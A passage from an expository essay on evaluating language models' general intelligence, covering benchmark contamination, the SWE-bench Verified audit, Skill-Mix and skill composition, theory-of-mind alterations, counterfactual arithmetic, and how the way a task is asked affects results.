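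Their definition of a match is broad and includes any training item that teaches enough to solve the test item, even a more general problem with the same solution. One MBPP task is to flatten a list that contains other lists, which programmers do routinely, so a figure of 100 per cent is not very surprising. A critic could fairly object that this definition treats ordinary teaching as contamination.

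A second experiment partly answers the objection. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent, and it rose as much on the untrained half. If the training had taught reasoning in general, it should also have helped with TrueDetective, a similar benchmark, but the score there stayed at about 28 per cent. However, random guessing on TrueDetective gives about 24 per cent, so the benchmark may simply have been too hard for any improvement to show. For MBPP the gain did carry over, raising the score on a related programming benchmark from 55 to 67 per cent. Still, the MuSR result shows that a model can improve on questions it has never seen in any wording by practising others from the same benchmark, and a search for copies of the unseen questions would find nothing.

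### Writing new questions

A tester can avoid searching the training text by using problems that people wrote after the model's training ended. This rules out exact copies if the model can't look things up on the web and the developer's stated cutoff date covers every later round of training. The training text may still contain paraphrases, because a new exam or contest problem often reuses an old idea. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the easier a CodeForces problem was, the more likely the training text was to contain a match, and new easy problems probably resemble older ones too. The problems also stop being new once they are online and the next model trains on them.

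Test questions stay new to models for longer if they are kept private. But testing a commercial model means sending the questions to a company that could train on them. Outsiders also can't inspect a private test, so they have to take the tester's word that the questions are sound and differ from public ones.

The most careful comparison of old and new questions is GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI built to match GSM8k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, matching the originals in the number of steps and the size of the answers. A model that has only memorised GSM8k should do much worse on GSM1k. This holds only if the two sets are equally hard, which the team checked in several ways. People who saw four old problems and one new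 one picked out the new one 21.83 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 20 per cent. People working under a time limit solved about as many new problems as old ones. Two older models trained only on text from before 2021, which could not have seen GSM8k, also did about equally well on both sets.

Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems in GSM1k, and nearly every version of Phi and Mistral did worse. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which did 6 per cent worse, solved more than half of the new problems, so it was not just reciting answers.

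Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8k's test questions, which should be a sign of having read them. Models that were more likely to generate it tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops was quite unlikely to generate the text. It had trained on synthetic worked solutions, which may have taught it the benchmark's chains of reasoning without exposing it to the questions.

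The leading models' scores did not drop on GSM1k, which is good evidence that they had not merely memorised GSM8k's answers. But a model that had learned a template for how such problems usually go would do equally well on both tests, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately made GSM1k so similar to GSM8k that people could hardly tell them apart. To detect such a template, a tester has to change the logic of a problem so that the usual solution fails.

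### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also be misleading for reasons unrelated to training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers long cited when advertising their models. Each task is a real bug report from one of 12 public software projects. The model gets the report and the faulty code and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported two problems with the benchmark that are easy to confuse, although they distort scores in opposite directions.

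One problem was faulty tests. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the 500 in the benchmark. The 59.4 per cent rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, and those are more likely to have faulty tests. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for repairs that the task had not asked for. Faults like these make a model look worse than it is.

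The other problem was exposure to the tasks in training, which makes a model look better than it is. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The prompts pushed the models to remember, so the results show what was in their training but not whether they relied on it when solving tasks normally. OpenAI published examples but no count of exposed tasks, so nobody can correct a model's score for the exposure.

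Some tasks had both problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not require. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the setting was added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, which the model could have learned from the release notes. Knowledge from training let it pass an unfair test that a good programmer without that knowledge would have failed.

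OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Reviewers found the faulty tests because they could read them, which is an argument against relying on private tests alone.

### New combinations of old skills

The best reply to all this is that a task can be new even if every part of it is old. Most English sentences are new combinations of familiar words, so the people who write them aren't recalling them. Arora and Goyal (2023) make this argument mathematically in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They assume that each piece of text draws on a few randomly chosen basic skills, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. With thousands of skills, there are far more possible combinations than pieces of training text. If a model can handle even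 a tenth of these combinations, it must be handling many that weren't in its training text.

Arora and Goyal's theory also explains how a model could learn to combine skills. A model's prediction errors fall predictably as developers enlarge the model and its training text. If the text mixes skills at random, errors can't fall across all the text unless the model also gets better at passages that need several skills together. Arora and Goyal prove that, on their assumptions, competence at combinations grows almost as fast as competence at single skills. The assumption of random mixing is the weak point, because writers combine some skills often and others hardly ever.

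Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, built Skill-Mix to test the idea. They listed 101 language skills, all listed or with entries on Wikipedia, and 100 fairly rare topics such as sewing and duelling. Skill-Mix picks a few skills and a topic at random, and the model has to write a short text on the topic that shows all the skills. The prompt defines each skill and gives an example. A second model marks the text for each skill, relevance, coherence and length. Given duelling and four skills, including metaphor and self-serving bias, GPT-4 wrote a duellist's boast that ended: "Defeat? Only possible due to an uneven battlefield, not my inadequacy." The researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average for a four-skill test.

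There are about 75 million ways to choose five skills from 100, and with 100 topics that makes about 7.5 billion combinations (7.9 billion with the actual 101 skills). That sounds like too many for a model to have seen, but the number alone doesn't prove it, since Yu and colleagues put the training text at up to 50 billion sentences. The argument also needs the skills and topics to be rare. After removing the 17 commonest skills, they estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44 per cent of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22 per cent. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of sentences with one particular combination of five skills and a topic is

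0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

So the text contains at most about 7 per cent of the five-skill combinations and 0.1 per cent of the six-skill ones. On this harder version of the test, GPT-4 got full marks on 12 per cent of five-skill combinations and 8 per cent of six-skill ones. Even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, about two fifths of its five-skill successes and nearly all its six-skill successes were on combinations it had not seen.

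The result for six skills is much safer than the result for five. Yu and colleagues made their estimates from an open collection of text, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training text. If the real training text was twice as large as that collection, it could have contained 14 per cent of the five-skill combinations, more than GPT-4 got right. For the same to be true of six skills, it would have to be about 80 times as large. They checked the assumption of independence only for pairs of skills. GPT-4 also marked its own answers, and the score for each combination was the best of three attempts. But no other model of 2023 came close to GPT-4's scores. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat got full marks on only 2 per cent of three-skill combinations, even under the more lenient marking.

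Later studies found that models can learn to combine skills. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained a small model, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, on about 14,000 texts that each showed one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. When asked to combine three skills from other categories, such as logic and common sense, the trained model earned full marks 37 per cent of the time, up from 4 per cent before training. Training on single skills alone raised this only to 5 per cent, although the model became much better at each skill by itself. Combining skills therefore seems to be a separate ability from using each one. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) reports that a small model taught two kinds of logical argument separately could then use both in one text without having practised the pair.

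The same findings make Skill-Mix less useful as a test of newer models. Zhao and colleagues got their improvement by training on the same kind of prompt and marking scheme that they tested with, so a developer could train a model specifically for Skill-Mix, as for any other test. Yu and colleagues anticipated this and released only ten of their skills.

### Whether new combinations are enough

Skill-Mix makes it very unlikely that GPT-4 had already read the six-skill texts it wrote, or close paraphrases of them. A more modest explanation is that the model learned each skill from many examples and also learned a general way of fitting skills into a short text. If so, we would expect it to succeed with new combinations, so the likelihood ratio against this explanation is close to 1, however many billions of combinations there are.

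Combining skills is also easier in Skill-Mix than in many other tasks, because the skills don't have to affect one another much. A writer can add a metaphor to nearly any sentence without changing the argument, whereas an arithmetic mistake in planning a trip makes the timetable wrong.

In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks that chain different skills together. A model might, for example, have to derive a quantity and then use it in a schedule. All eight commercial models did worse on a skill inside a mixed chain than on questions that needed only that skill. The losses ranged from about 4 to 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 75.0 to 70.7 per cent, and GPT-5.4-mini from 29.9 to 19.9 per cent. The most common failure was to keep using the previous step's skill when the next step needed a different one. A model that could not combine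 skills at all would have failed these tasks, but the stronger models lost only a few points.

Training can improve performance on longer chains too. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made of two linked parts and tested them on problems made of three. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 74 per cent, against 46 per cent for the same model trained on ordinary problems. But the improvement may depend on how the parts fit together. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to build expressions of shapes not seen in training, but they stayed weak on certain lopsided shapes, even at the same depth, whereas a fully general method of combining should work equally well on any shape.

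Whether new combinations of familiar skills are novel enough to show general intelligence depends on the definition. If generality means competence across many unlike tasks, they count for a great deal, because most of what people call new in daily work combines familiar skills in an unfamiliar way. The "equiantonyms" of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are an example, since they combine two familiar ideas, opposites and letter counts. Chollet's definition requires more than new combinations. It concerns how efficiently a system acquires skills it lacks, whereas Skill-Mix uses skills that every model has read about on Wikipedia. A test closer to his definition would include an invented skill whose rules contradict the usual ones, and would count how many examples the model needed before it could combine that skill with the others.

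## Whether success survives small changes to the task

A model that has learned a template can solve new problems that fit the template. Testers can detect this reliance on a template by changing a task's details while keeping its logic, or by changing its logic while keeping its wording and format similar. A system that uses a general method should be unaffected by changes to the details but adjust its answers when the logic changes.

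The cat story that Lee tried on GPT-4 can show both kinds of change. In the original, John will look for the cat in the basket, where he left it, not in the box, where Mark put it. A tester could rename the men Priya and Tom, and turn the cat into a passport, the basket into a drawer and the box into a suitcase. The right answer would still be the first container, even though almost every noun has changed. The tester could instead keep the original story and add one sentence saying that Mark phoned John to tell him about the move, which would change the right answer to the box. A model that has only learned to name the first container would get the passport version right and the phone call version wrong.

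Passing the first kind of test rules out memory of the exact wording, but not the use of a template. GSM1k was a test of this kind, so the leading models' good results on it left templates as a possible explanation. The second kind can rule out a template, but only when combined with the first. A model that switched its answer whenever the story contained an unexpected sentence would pass the version with the phone call, but it would also wrongly switch if Mark had phoned about the weather.

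### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

In early 2023, Kosinski claimed in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that language models had acquired theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. He gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. The first GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40 per cent, which he compared with children aged three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70 per cent, like six-year-olds. According to Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Kosinski put GPT-3.5 at about the level of nine-year-olds.

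Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, changed the logic of two of Kosinski's stories. One was the story of John, Mark and the cat. In the other, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see into it, but she reads the label. GPT-3.5 had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". The model computes a probability for each possible next word, so a tester can see how strongly it favours an answer. In the original stories, it gave 99 per cent to "chocolate" for the bag and 98 per cent to "basket" for the cat, both correct. Ullman then wrote four variations on each story in which that answer would be wrong, and asked the model two questions about each variation.

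| Ullman's change | What the character should think | Probability of the old answer: what she or he believes | Probability of the old answer: what she loves eating, or where he will look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | nothing definite | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she trusts has told her about the popcorn | popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% | 63% |
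| The cat's containers are transparent | in the box | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | on the box | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John about the move | in the box | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | in the box | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 answered the belief question almost as if Ullman had changed nothing, as we would expect from a model that has learned how such stories usually end. The last row is the most damaging because it adds so little to work out. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so a model that tracked beliefs at all should find his belief at least as easy to predict as John's.

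A meaningless change to the prompt could also alter the model's answer. In an earlier version of the paper, Ullman reported that the model got both questions about the transparent bag wrong. He later found that his prompt had contained a double space before one sentence. With a single space, the model preferred "popcorn" on the second question, by 58 per cent to 36, and with a double space it preferred "chocolate".

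Ullman's eight stories are examples and cannot give a failure rate. He says he tried other cases and did not list them all, so his selection is open to the same objection as the Microsoft researchers' successes. He replies that some failures should count for more than an average. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99 per cent, but nobody should conclude that it can multiply. Correct answers to the easy questions have a likelihood ratio near 1, because a memorised table would produce them too, whereas a correct answer to the long one would be evidence of a method. This argument is right up to a point, but a person who knows how to multiply may also get 213 × 261 wrong, and one slip would not show that she had only memorised the table.

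Kosinski made his test stricter in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each of the 40 tasks had a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. To solve a task, a model had to get all eight stories right. The true-belief stories check whether success survives a small change, since a model that always names the object's old location fails them. On this version, GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, which is about as many as six-year-olds solve.

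All-or-nothing scoring makes these percentages hard to compare with the earlier ones. Kosinski's preprint reports 640 prompts, or 16 for each task. If errors fall independently, a model that gets 98 per cent of single answers right will solve about 72 per cent of the tasks (0.98 to the 16th power), and one that gets 90 per cent right will solve only 19 per cent. So GPT-3.5's score of 20 per cent could mean that it answered nine questions in ten correctly, or that it failed nearly all the true-belief stories. These possibilities have opposite implications for whether it used a template, and the total alone doesn't distinguish them.

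In a published letter on this work, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for further controls, especially for associative learning. They pointed out that researchers studying animals and children have built their cases for theory of mind gradually, from several kinds of evidence that agree.

### What a transparent container asks of the reader

One reply to Ullman is that his changes not only alter what the character believes but also require extra inferences, so a model that tracks beliefs correctly may still fail. To answer correctly when the bag is transparent, a reader must infer that Sam can see through the plastic, that she looks at the bag when she reads the label, and that she recognises what she sees.

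Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested these steps separately. They used 14 stories about transparent containers and ran each version 20 times on GPT-4. The model had to choose between two words, such as "jam" and "ice cream", so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 was right only 20 per cent of the time. Explaining that anyone could see inside made no difference. When the story said that the character looked at the container, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent, still below guessing. When it said that she looked and recognised what was inside, accuracy rose to 90 per cent.

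The team then checked whether any extra sentence would have helped. A sentence of the same length, saying that the character recognised what the label said, gave a success rate of only 27 per cent. Saying that she visualised what was inside gave 56 per cent. So most of the improvement came from what the sentence said. GPT-3.5, by contrast, reached only 54 per cent even when the story said that the character recognised the contents.

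This is good evidence that GPT-4 could use a character's knowledge once the story had stated it, which a model with only a fixed ending for such stories could not do. But the helpful sentence nearly gives the answer away, and people don't normally need to be told that someone who looks at ice cream recognises it. The result places the failure in an ordinary inference about seeing rather than in reasoning about beliefs. This helps to defend the claim that GPT-4 had theory of mind, but it does less to defend a claim of general intelligence, which requires both abilities. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, likewise warn that such tests may not measure theory of mind alone.

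### How people do on the same stories

Ullman assumed that his changes would not trouble anyone who has theory of mind. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption as part of a larger comparison of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2 with 1,907 people. The study ran each of its tests in 15 separate chats with each model and added new items with the same logic as the published ones. The models and the people were nearly perfect on ordinary false-belief stories, both published and new. In a control study with alterations like Ullman's, the GPT models did badly, as they had for Ullman, but 757 people also failed on half of the alterations.

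The human result makes a model's failure weaker evidence that it lacks theory of mind. Some of the people may have skimmed the story and answered from habit, as critics say models do. Suppose a system that has only a template always fails an altered story. If people with theory of mind fail the same story 5 per cent of the time, failure is 20 times as likely from the template as from the real ability. The ratio drops to two if people fail it half the time. Alterations that people handle easily are therefore better tests for models.

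Strachan and colleagues also found a high score that came from a bias. In their test of faux pas, one character says something hurtful without knowing the facts. In one story, Jill has put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether the speaker knew the relevant fact, here that the curtains were new, and the right answer is no in every story. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, beat the human participants, with a perfect score in all but one run. Its advantage proved illusory when the researchers changed how likely it was that the speaker knew, and they suspect the model was inclined to say that people didn't know things. GPT-4 did worse than people on the original question because it usually answered that it couldn't tell from the story, but when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker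 knew or didn't know, it was right every time.

### Newer models on newly written stories

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so a new model that passes them may have been trained on them. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote a new story for each of the eight alterations. In one, Jake comes across a shoe box labelled "nike shoes" that holds children's toys. They report scores for seven of the alterations, with two questions on each, for GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which write out their working before they answer.

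These models passed most of the alterations that GPT-3.5 had failed. Claude got full marks on all ten questions about five of the alterations, including the transparent box, the trusted friend and the phone call. With its written reasoning switched off, it earned 7 points out of 10. In one case, Jake had packed the toys and written the misleading label himself, but Claude answered that he would believe the label. When the researchers asked why, it reversed itself and explained that Jake had just packed the toys. It could evidently work out the answer but had not done so the first time. de Haan and colleagues conclude that training in step-by-step reasoning makes models more likely to use an ability they already have, and doubt that it creates a new one.

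Every model did poorly on the other two alterations. In both, a flower is moved while Adu is out of the room, from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium in one story and from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase in the other. Adu should see the flower as soon as he comes back, but the models answered that he would look where he had left it. Only GPT-5 earned any marks, half of those available for the aquarium story. Claude's summary of its reasoning on the suitcase story describes the story as "a classic false belief task" and then gives the usual answer to that task.

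de Haan and colleagues think that these two stories require a reader to picture the room, which people do without noticing. Claude's working suggests a simpler explanation, that it recognised the type of story and stopped looking for differences. A tester could separate the two by first asking what Adu sees when he walks in. If Claude answers "the flower on the suitcase" and still sends him to the chest, picturing the room wasn't the problem.

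Flaws in the stories also explain some of the failures. Ullman had written that John looks around the room, but the new suitcase story leaves this out while keeping the line that Adu doesn't know what happened, so a reader could reasonably answer that Adu heads for the chest. Some of the other questions are also unclear. GPT-5 scored zero on which way a driver who can't read will turn at a road sign, although nothing in the story settles it. The study shows a large improvement since 2023, but it used one story for each alteration and tested no people for comparison, so it can't establish how large the remaining weakness is. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook published this October, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) still describe the best models as matching people on many of these tests but brittle when testers make simple changes.

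### Addition in base 9

In a counterfactual task, the tester keeps a familiar procedure but changes one of its assumptions. Arithmetic suits this well because each sum has one correct answer, whereas people can disagree about what a character in a story would do. In ordinary addition we carry when a column reaches ten, but in base 9 we carry when it reaches nine. So 35 + 27 is 62 in base ten, but in base 9 the right-hand column adds up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, and the answer is 63. Someone who understands why carrying works can adapt to this, though slowly, while someone who has only memorised sums will write 62.

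Wu and colleagues gave language models this and other counterfactual tasks in 2023. The models were much less accurate than on the ordinary versions, but they often still did better than they would have by ignoring the changed rule. The drop in accuracy shows that part of the ordinary score depended on familiarity, though some of the procedure must have carried over for the models to succeed as often as they did.

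Interpreting a moderate score requires knowing what a model would score by ignoring the new rule. In base 9, a sum has the same answer as in base ten if no column reaches nine, as in 32 + 14 = 46. This is true of about a quarter of sums of two two-digit base-9 numbers, so a model that always added in base ten would score about 25 per cent on a random set. It would score zero if the tester left those sums out. A score of 60 per cent on that harder set would be strong evidence that the model can add in base 9, though far from perfectly.

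### A likely sentence and an unlikely one

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted language models' failures from how the models are trained. Autoregression means predicting each word from the ones before it. The researchers expected a system trained to predict web text to do better on tasks that are common on the web, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if neither should affect how the task is solved. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

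One test used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet and is decoded by counting back the same number. The most common version on the web uses 13 places and is over 100 times as common as the version with 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a 13-place message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence in the 12-place cipher, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English of roughly the right length, so the model seems to have used a little of the coded text and filled in the rest with something plausible.

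Accuracy also depends on how likely the answer is, which is stranger because the cipher stays the same and only the hidden message changes. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages that were likely sequences of words and 13 per cent of unlikely ones. When reversing a list of words, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent if it was not. The team found similar gaps between common and rare versions of a task. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. On Pig Latin, a children's word game, it scored 42 per cent with the usual rules and 23 per cent with a rare variant.

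McCoy and colleagues read these gaps as traces of next-word prediction. They had predicted this pattern, which makes it better evidence than a collection of odd failures. But GPT-4 may still have had a method for decoding. A system that decodes each letter correctly 98 per cent of the time will get a 50-letter message entirely right only about 36 per cent of the time. If it also repairs its errors by choosing whatever makes sense, as people do with bad handwriting, it will do much better on likely messages than on unlikely ones. The pattern therefore fits a general but inaccurate method helped by guesswork, as well as guesswork alone. GPT-4's remark about the apocalypse looks more like guesswork, but it decoded 13 per cent of unlikely messages correctly, which is too many for a system that was only guessing sentences.

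A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated part of the work on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to produce long working before answering. o1-preview decoded 47 per cent of messages when the answers were least likely and 92 per cent when they were most likely. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's best, but its gap between likely and unlikely answers was a little wider than GPT-4's in percentage points.

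The penalty for rare versions of a task shrank much more. When forming acronyms, for example, o1-preview scored 100 per cent using the first letter of each word and 99.9 per cent using the second. Scores this close to the maximum can hide a difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, the model was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also did worse on the 12-place cipher than on the 13-place one again once the hidden messages were less likely. Even where accuracy was equal, o1-preview sometimes wrote far more working for the rare version.

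o1-preview is two years old, and McCoy and colleagues themselves suggested a remedy, letting the model run a short program. Many current systems can do that, and decoding a cipher by program is trivial. A good score from such a system would show that it can recognise the problem and write the program. It would not show whether the sensitivity to likely text has gone, since that could still affect tasks for which nobody can write a program.

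### Word problems and definitions

In GSM8K's problem about James and his letters, a tester can change the name and the numbers, and a model that can work through the problem should calculate the new answer. The tester can also add that James wrote five of the letters in green ink. This detail doesn't affect the answer, but a model that has learned to use every number in a word problem may subtract five.

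*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned GSM8k problems into templates and made both kinds of change. The models they tested lost accuracy when only the numbers changed, and lost far more when a problem contained an irrelevant clause. Unlike the GSM1k results, the second result suggests which pattern the models follow. They may use every number in a problem because school problems rarely include an irrelevant one.

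Both drops have less damaging explanations. Larger numbers make sums harder, so changing the numbers tests the method fairly only if the new sums are as easy as the old ones. An irrelevant clause can also mislead people, because readers, including children and adults who have sat many exams, normally assume that a writer has a reason for mentioning something. If people given the same clause lose five points and a model loses thirty, the evidence about the model is the difference between the two drops, not the thirty points alone.

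A model's answers to different questions about one idea can also be inconsistent. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that models commonly define a concept correctly and then misapply it. A model might explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, and then write one with eight syllables in the middle line. Teachers rely on a few key questions because a pupil who answers them well usually understands the concept. If models can answer such questions without that understanding, a benchmark made of them will overrate the models.

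People also recite rules they can't follow, and this doesn't always mean they misunderstand them. A model may know what a haiku is but be bad at counting syllables. Asking it to judge someone else's haiku would not rule out this explanation, because judging also requires counting. Failure is better evidence that a model doesn't understand a concept when applying the concept needs no second skill, or when the model has shown elsewhere that it has that skill.

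The figures in *GSM-Symbolic* and the Potemkin paper are for models from 2024 and 2025. Given the improvement on Ullman's alterations, it is unclear whether models from 2026 still make the same errors.

### A brittle method or a set of tricks

When small changes to a task lower a model's score, the details of its failures are more informative than the size of the fall, which critics and defenders often argue about. A fall from 95 to 60 per cent could come from a general method that breaks easily, or from a set of special tricks that happen to work on 60 per cent of the changed questions.

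Wrong answers can help distinguish a shaky method from a trick. A shaky method should produce near misses, such as a base 9 sum with a forgotten carry, while a trick should produce the correct answer to the familiar task, such as the base 10 answer of 62 when the base 9 answer is 63. On the stories about transparent containers, GPT-4 was right 20 per cent of the time. A system that was merely confused would have scored about 50 per cent by guessing, so GPT-4 must have been consistently giving the familiar answer.

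Changing a task's difficulty can also help distinguish a general method from a set of tricks. If a model has a general method, its accuracy should decline gradually as tasks get longer or need more steps, and should follow the same curve for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. If it has only a set of tricks, its accuracy should drop sharply on unfamiliar tasks, even short and easy ones. GPT-3.5 failed Ullman's question about Mark, though it was no harder than the one about John. By contrast, o1-preview handled easy versions of rare tasks almost perfectly and fell behind only on hard ones, which is closer to what a brittle method would produce.

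The kind of help that restores the right answer also matters. Giving the model time to work through the problem, or simply asking "why?", reveals nothing about a particular story. When such help corrects many different failures, as it did for Claude, the model probably had the method and wasn't using it. If each failure needs its own hint, the model is more likely to be relying on tricks. The sentence that corrected GPT-4's answers in the study by Pi and colleagues falls between these cases, because it worked in 13 of the 14 stories but supplied a specific missing step.

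A more direct test would be to train a model on stories with phone calls and trusted friends, then test it on stories with glass containers and people who cannot read. If the model learned that beliefs depend on what a person has seen and heard, it should improve on all of these stories, but if it learned only a trick, it should improve only on the kinds it was trained on. Olmo 3 improved on MuSR, including questions it wasn't trained on, but not on TrueDetective, so it may have learned a trick that works throughout MuSR but not beyond it.

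## How the way of asking changes the result

When researchers asked Claude why Jake would believe a label he had written himself, it corrected its answer. If they had recorded only the first answer, they would have marked the model as failing at something it could do one question later. Elicitation refers to the methods used to bring out what a model can do: the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in it, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets. People who disagree about general intelligence in language models often disagree about whether a bad result is due to the model or the elicitation.

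### Why a success usually counts for more than a failure

The problem was already known with GPT-3. *GPT 3*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes experiments from June 2020, including ways to get the best answers out of the model. Gwern writes that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," because a poor prompt, too few examples or an unlucky choice among the many possible continuations could spoil an answer. GPT-3 also read words in chunks of several letters, which made some tasks harder for it than they needed to be.

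A failure can be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, provided that a model with the ability would almost certainly have succeeded. Suppose that with a clumsy prompt, a model with the ability succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and a model without it succeeds 1 per cent of the time by luck. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 40 in favour of the ability. A failure has a ratio of 0.60/0.99, or about 0.6, so it lowers the odds by only about two fifths. If a better prompt raises the first success rate to 95 per cent and leaves the second unchanged, the ratio for a failure drops to 0.05/0.99, which divides the odds by about 20.

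A model's success is also weak evidence of its ability if the prompt gives away the answer, a tool solves the problem, or guessing would often succeed.

### When a failure has a fair excuse

Psychologists separate performance from competence for the same reason. A student may do well on an exam by cheating or badly because of panic, so the result may not reflect what the student knows. Van Duijn and colleagues cite the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. They give the example of a child who fails a false-belief test because she doesn't understand the wording of the question.

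Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers almost always apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models in one direction. Researchers suspect that a model with good scores may lack competence, but rarely consider that one with bad scores may have it. Millière and Rathkopf regard this as a human-centred bias, and think it comes from a reasonable wish to avoid mistakenly attributing human qualities to a program. They also warn against dismissing a model's method merely because people use a different one.

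Under their test, an excuse is fair if the extra demand lowers the score and is separate from the ability the tester wants to measure. They illustrate this with a 2024 study by Hu and Frank, who tested whether models are sensitive to grammar. One way is to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better. Another is to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The models often did better on the second measure. Commenting on grammar is a different skill from following it, so a model that fails only when asked to comment has a fair excuse.

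The test is harder to apply to a dispute about letter puzzles, which ask, for example, what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on new puzzles of this kind. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' scores fell. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which models do badly without a program to help. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap, since people also have to keep track of positions but can look back at the shuffled alphabet. But counting may not be separate from the ability under test, because seeing that E comes two places after C is most of the puzzle. Testers could at least check the explanation by asking the models to count positions in a shuffled alphabet with no puzzle attached. If the models count well but still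 fail the puzzles, they are failing for some other reason.

A model may also fail because it did too little computation before answering. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can process a sentence for more or fewer rounds before it produces a word. In an example that Millière and Rathkopf reproduce, someone puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. With only the number of rounds changed, the model rated "jars" the most likely word for the thing that was too big after a few rounds, but rated "glow sticks" more likely after additional rounds.

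People's mistakes weakened the evidence from Ullman's altered stories, and they matter for tests of grammar too. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that researchers may expect near-perfect scores from a model while ignoring the mistakes people make.

### Nested grammar with and without practice

In the sentence "The pupils whom the teacher whom the parents trust praises work hard," the verb "praises" has to agree with "teacher", although "parents" is nearer. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled nested sentences like this better than language models did.

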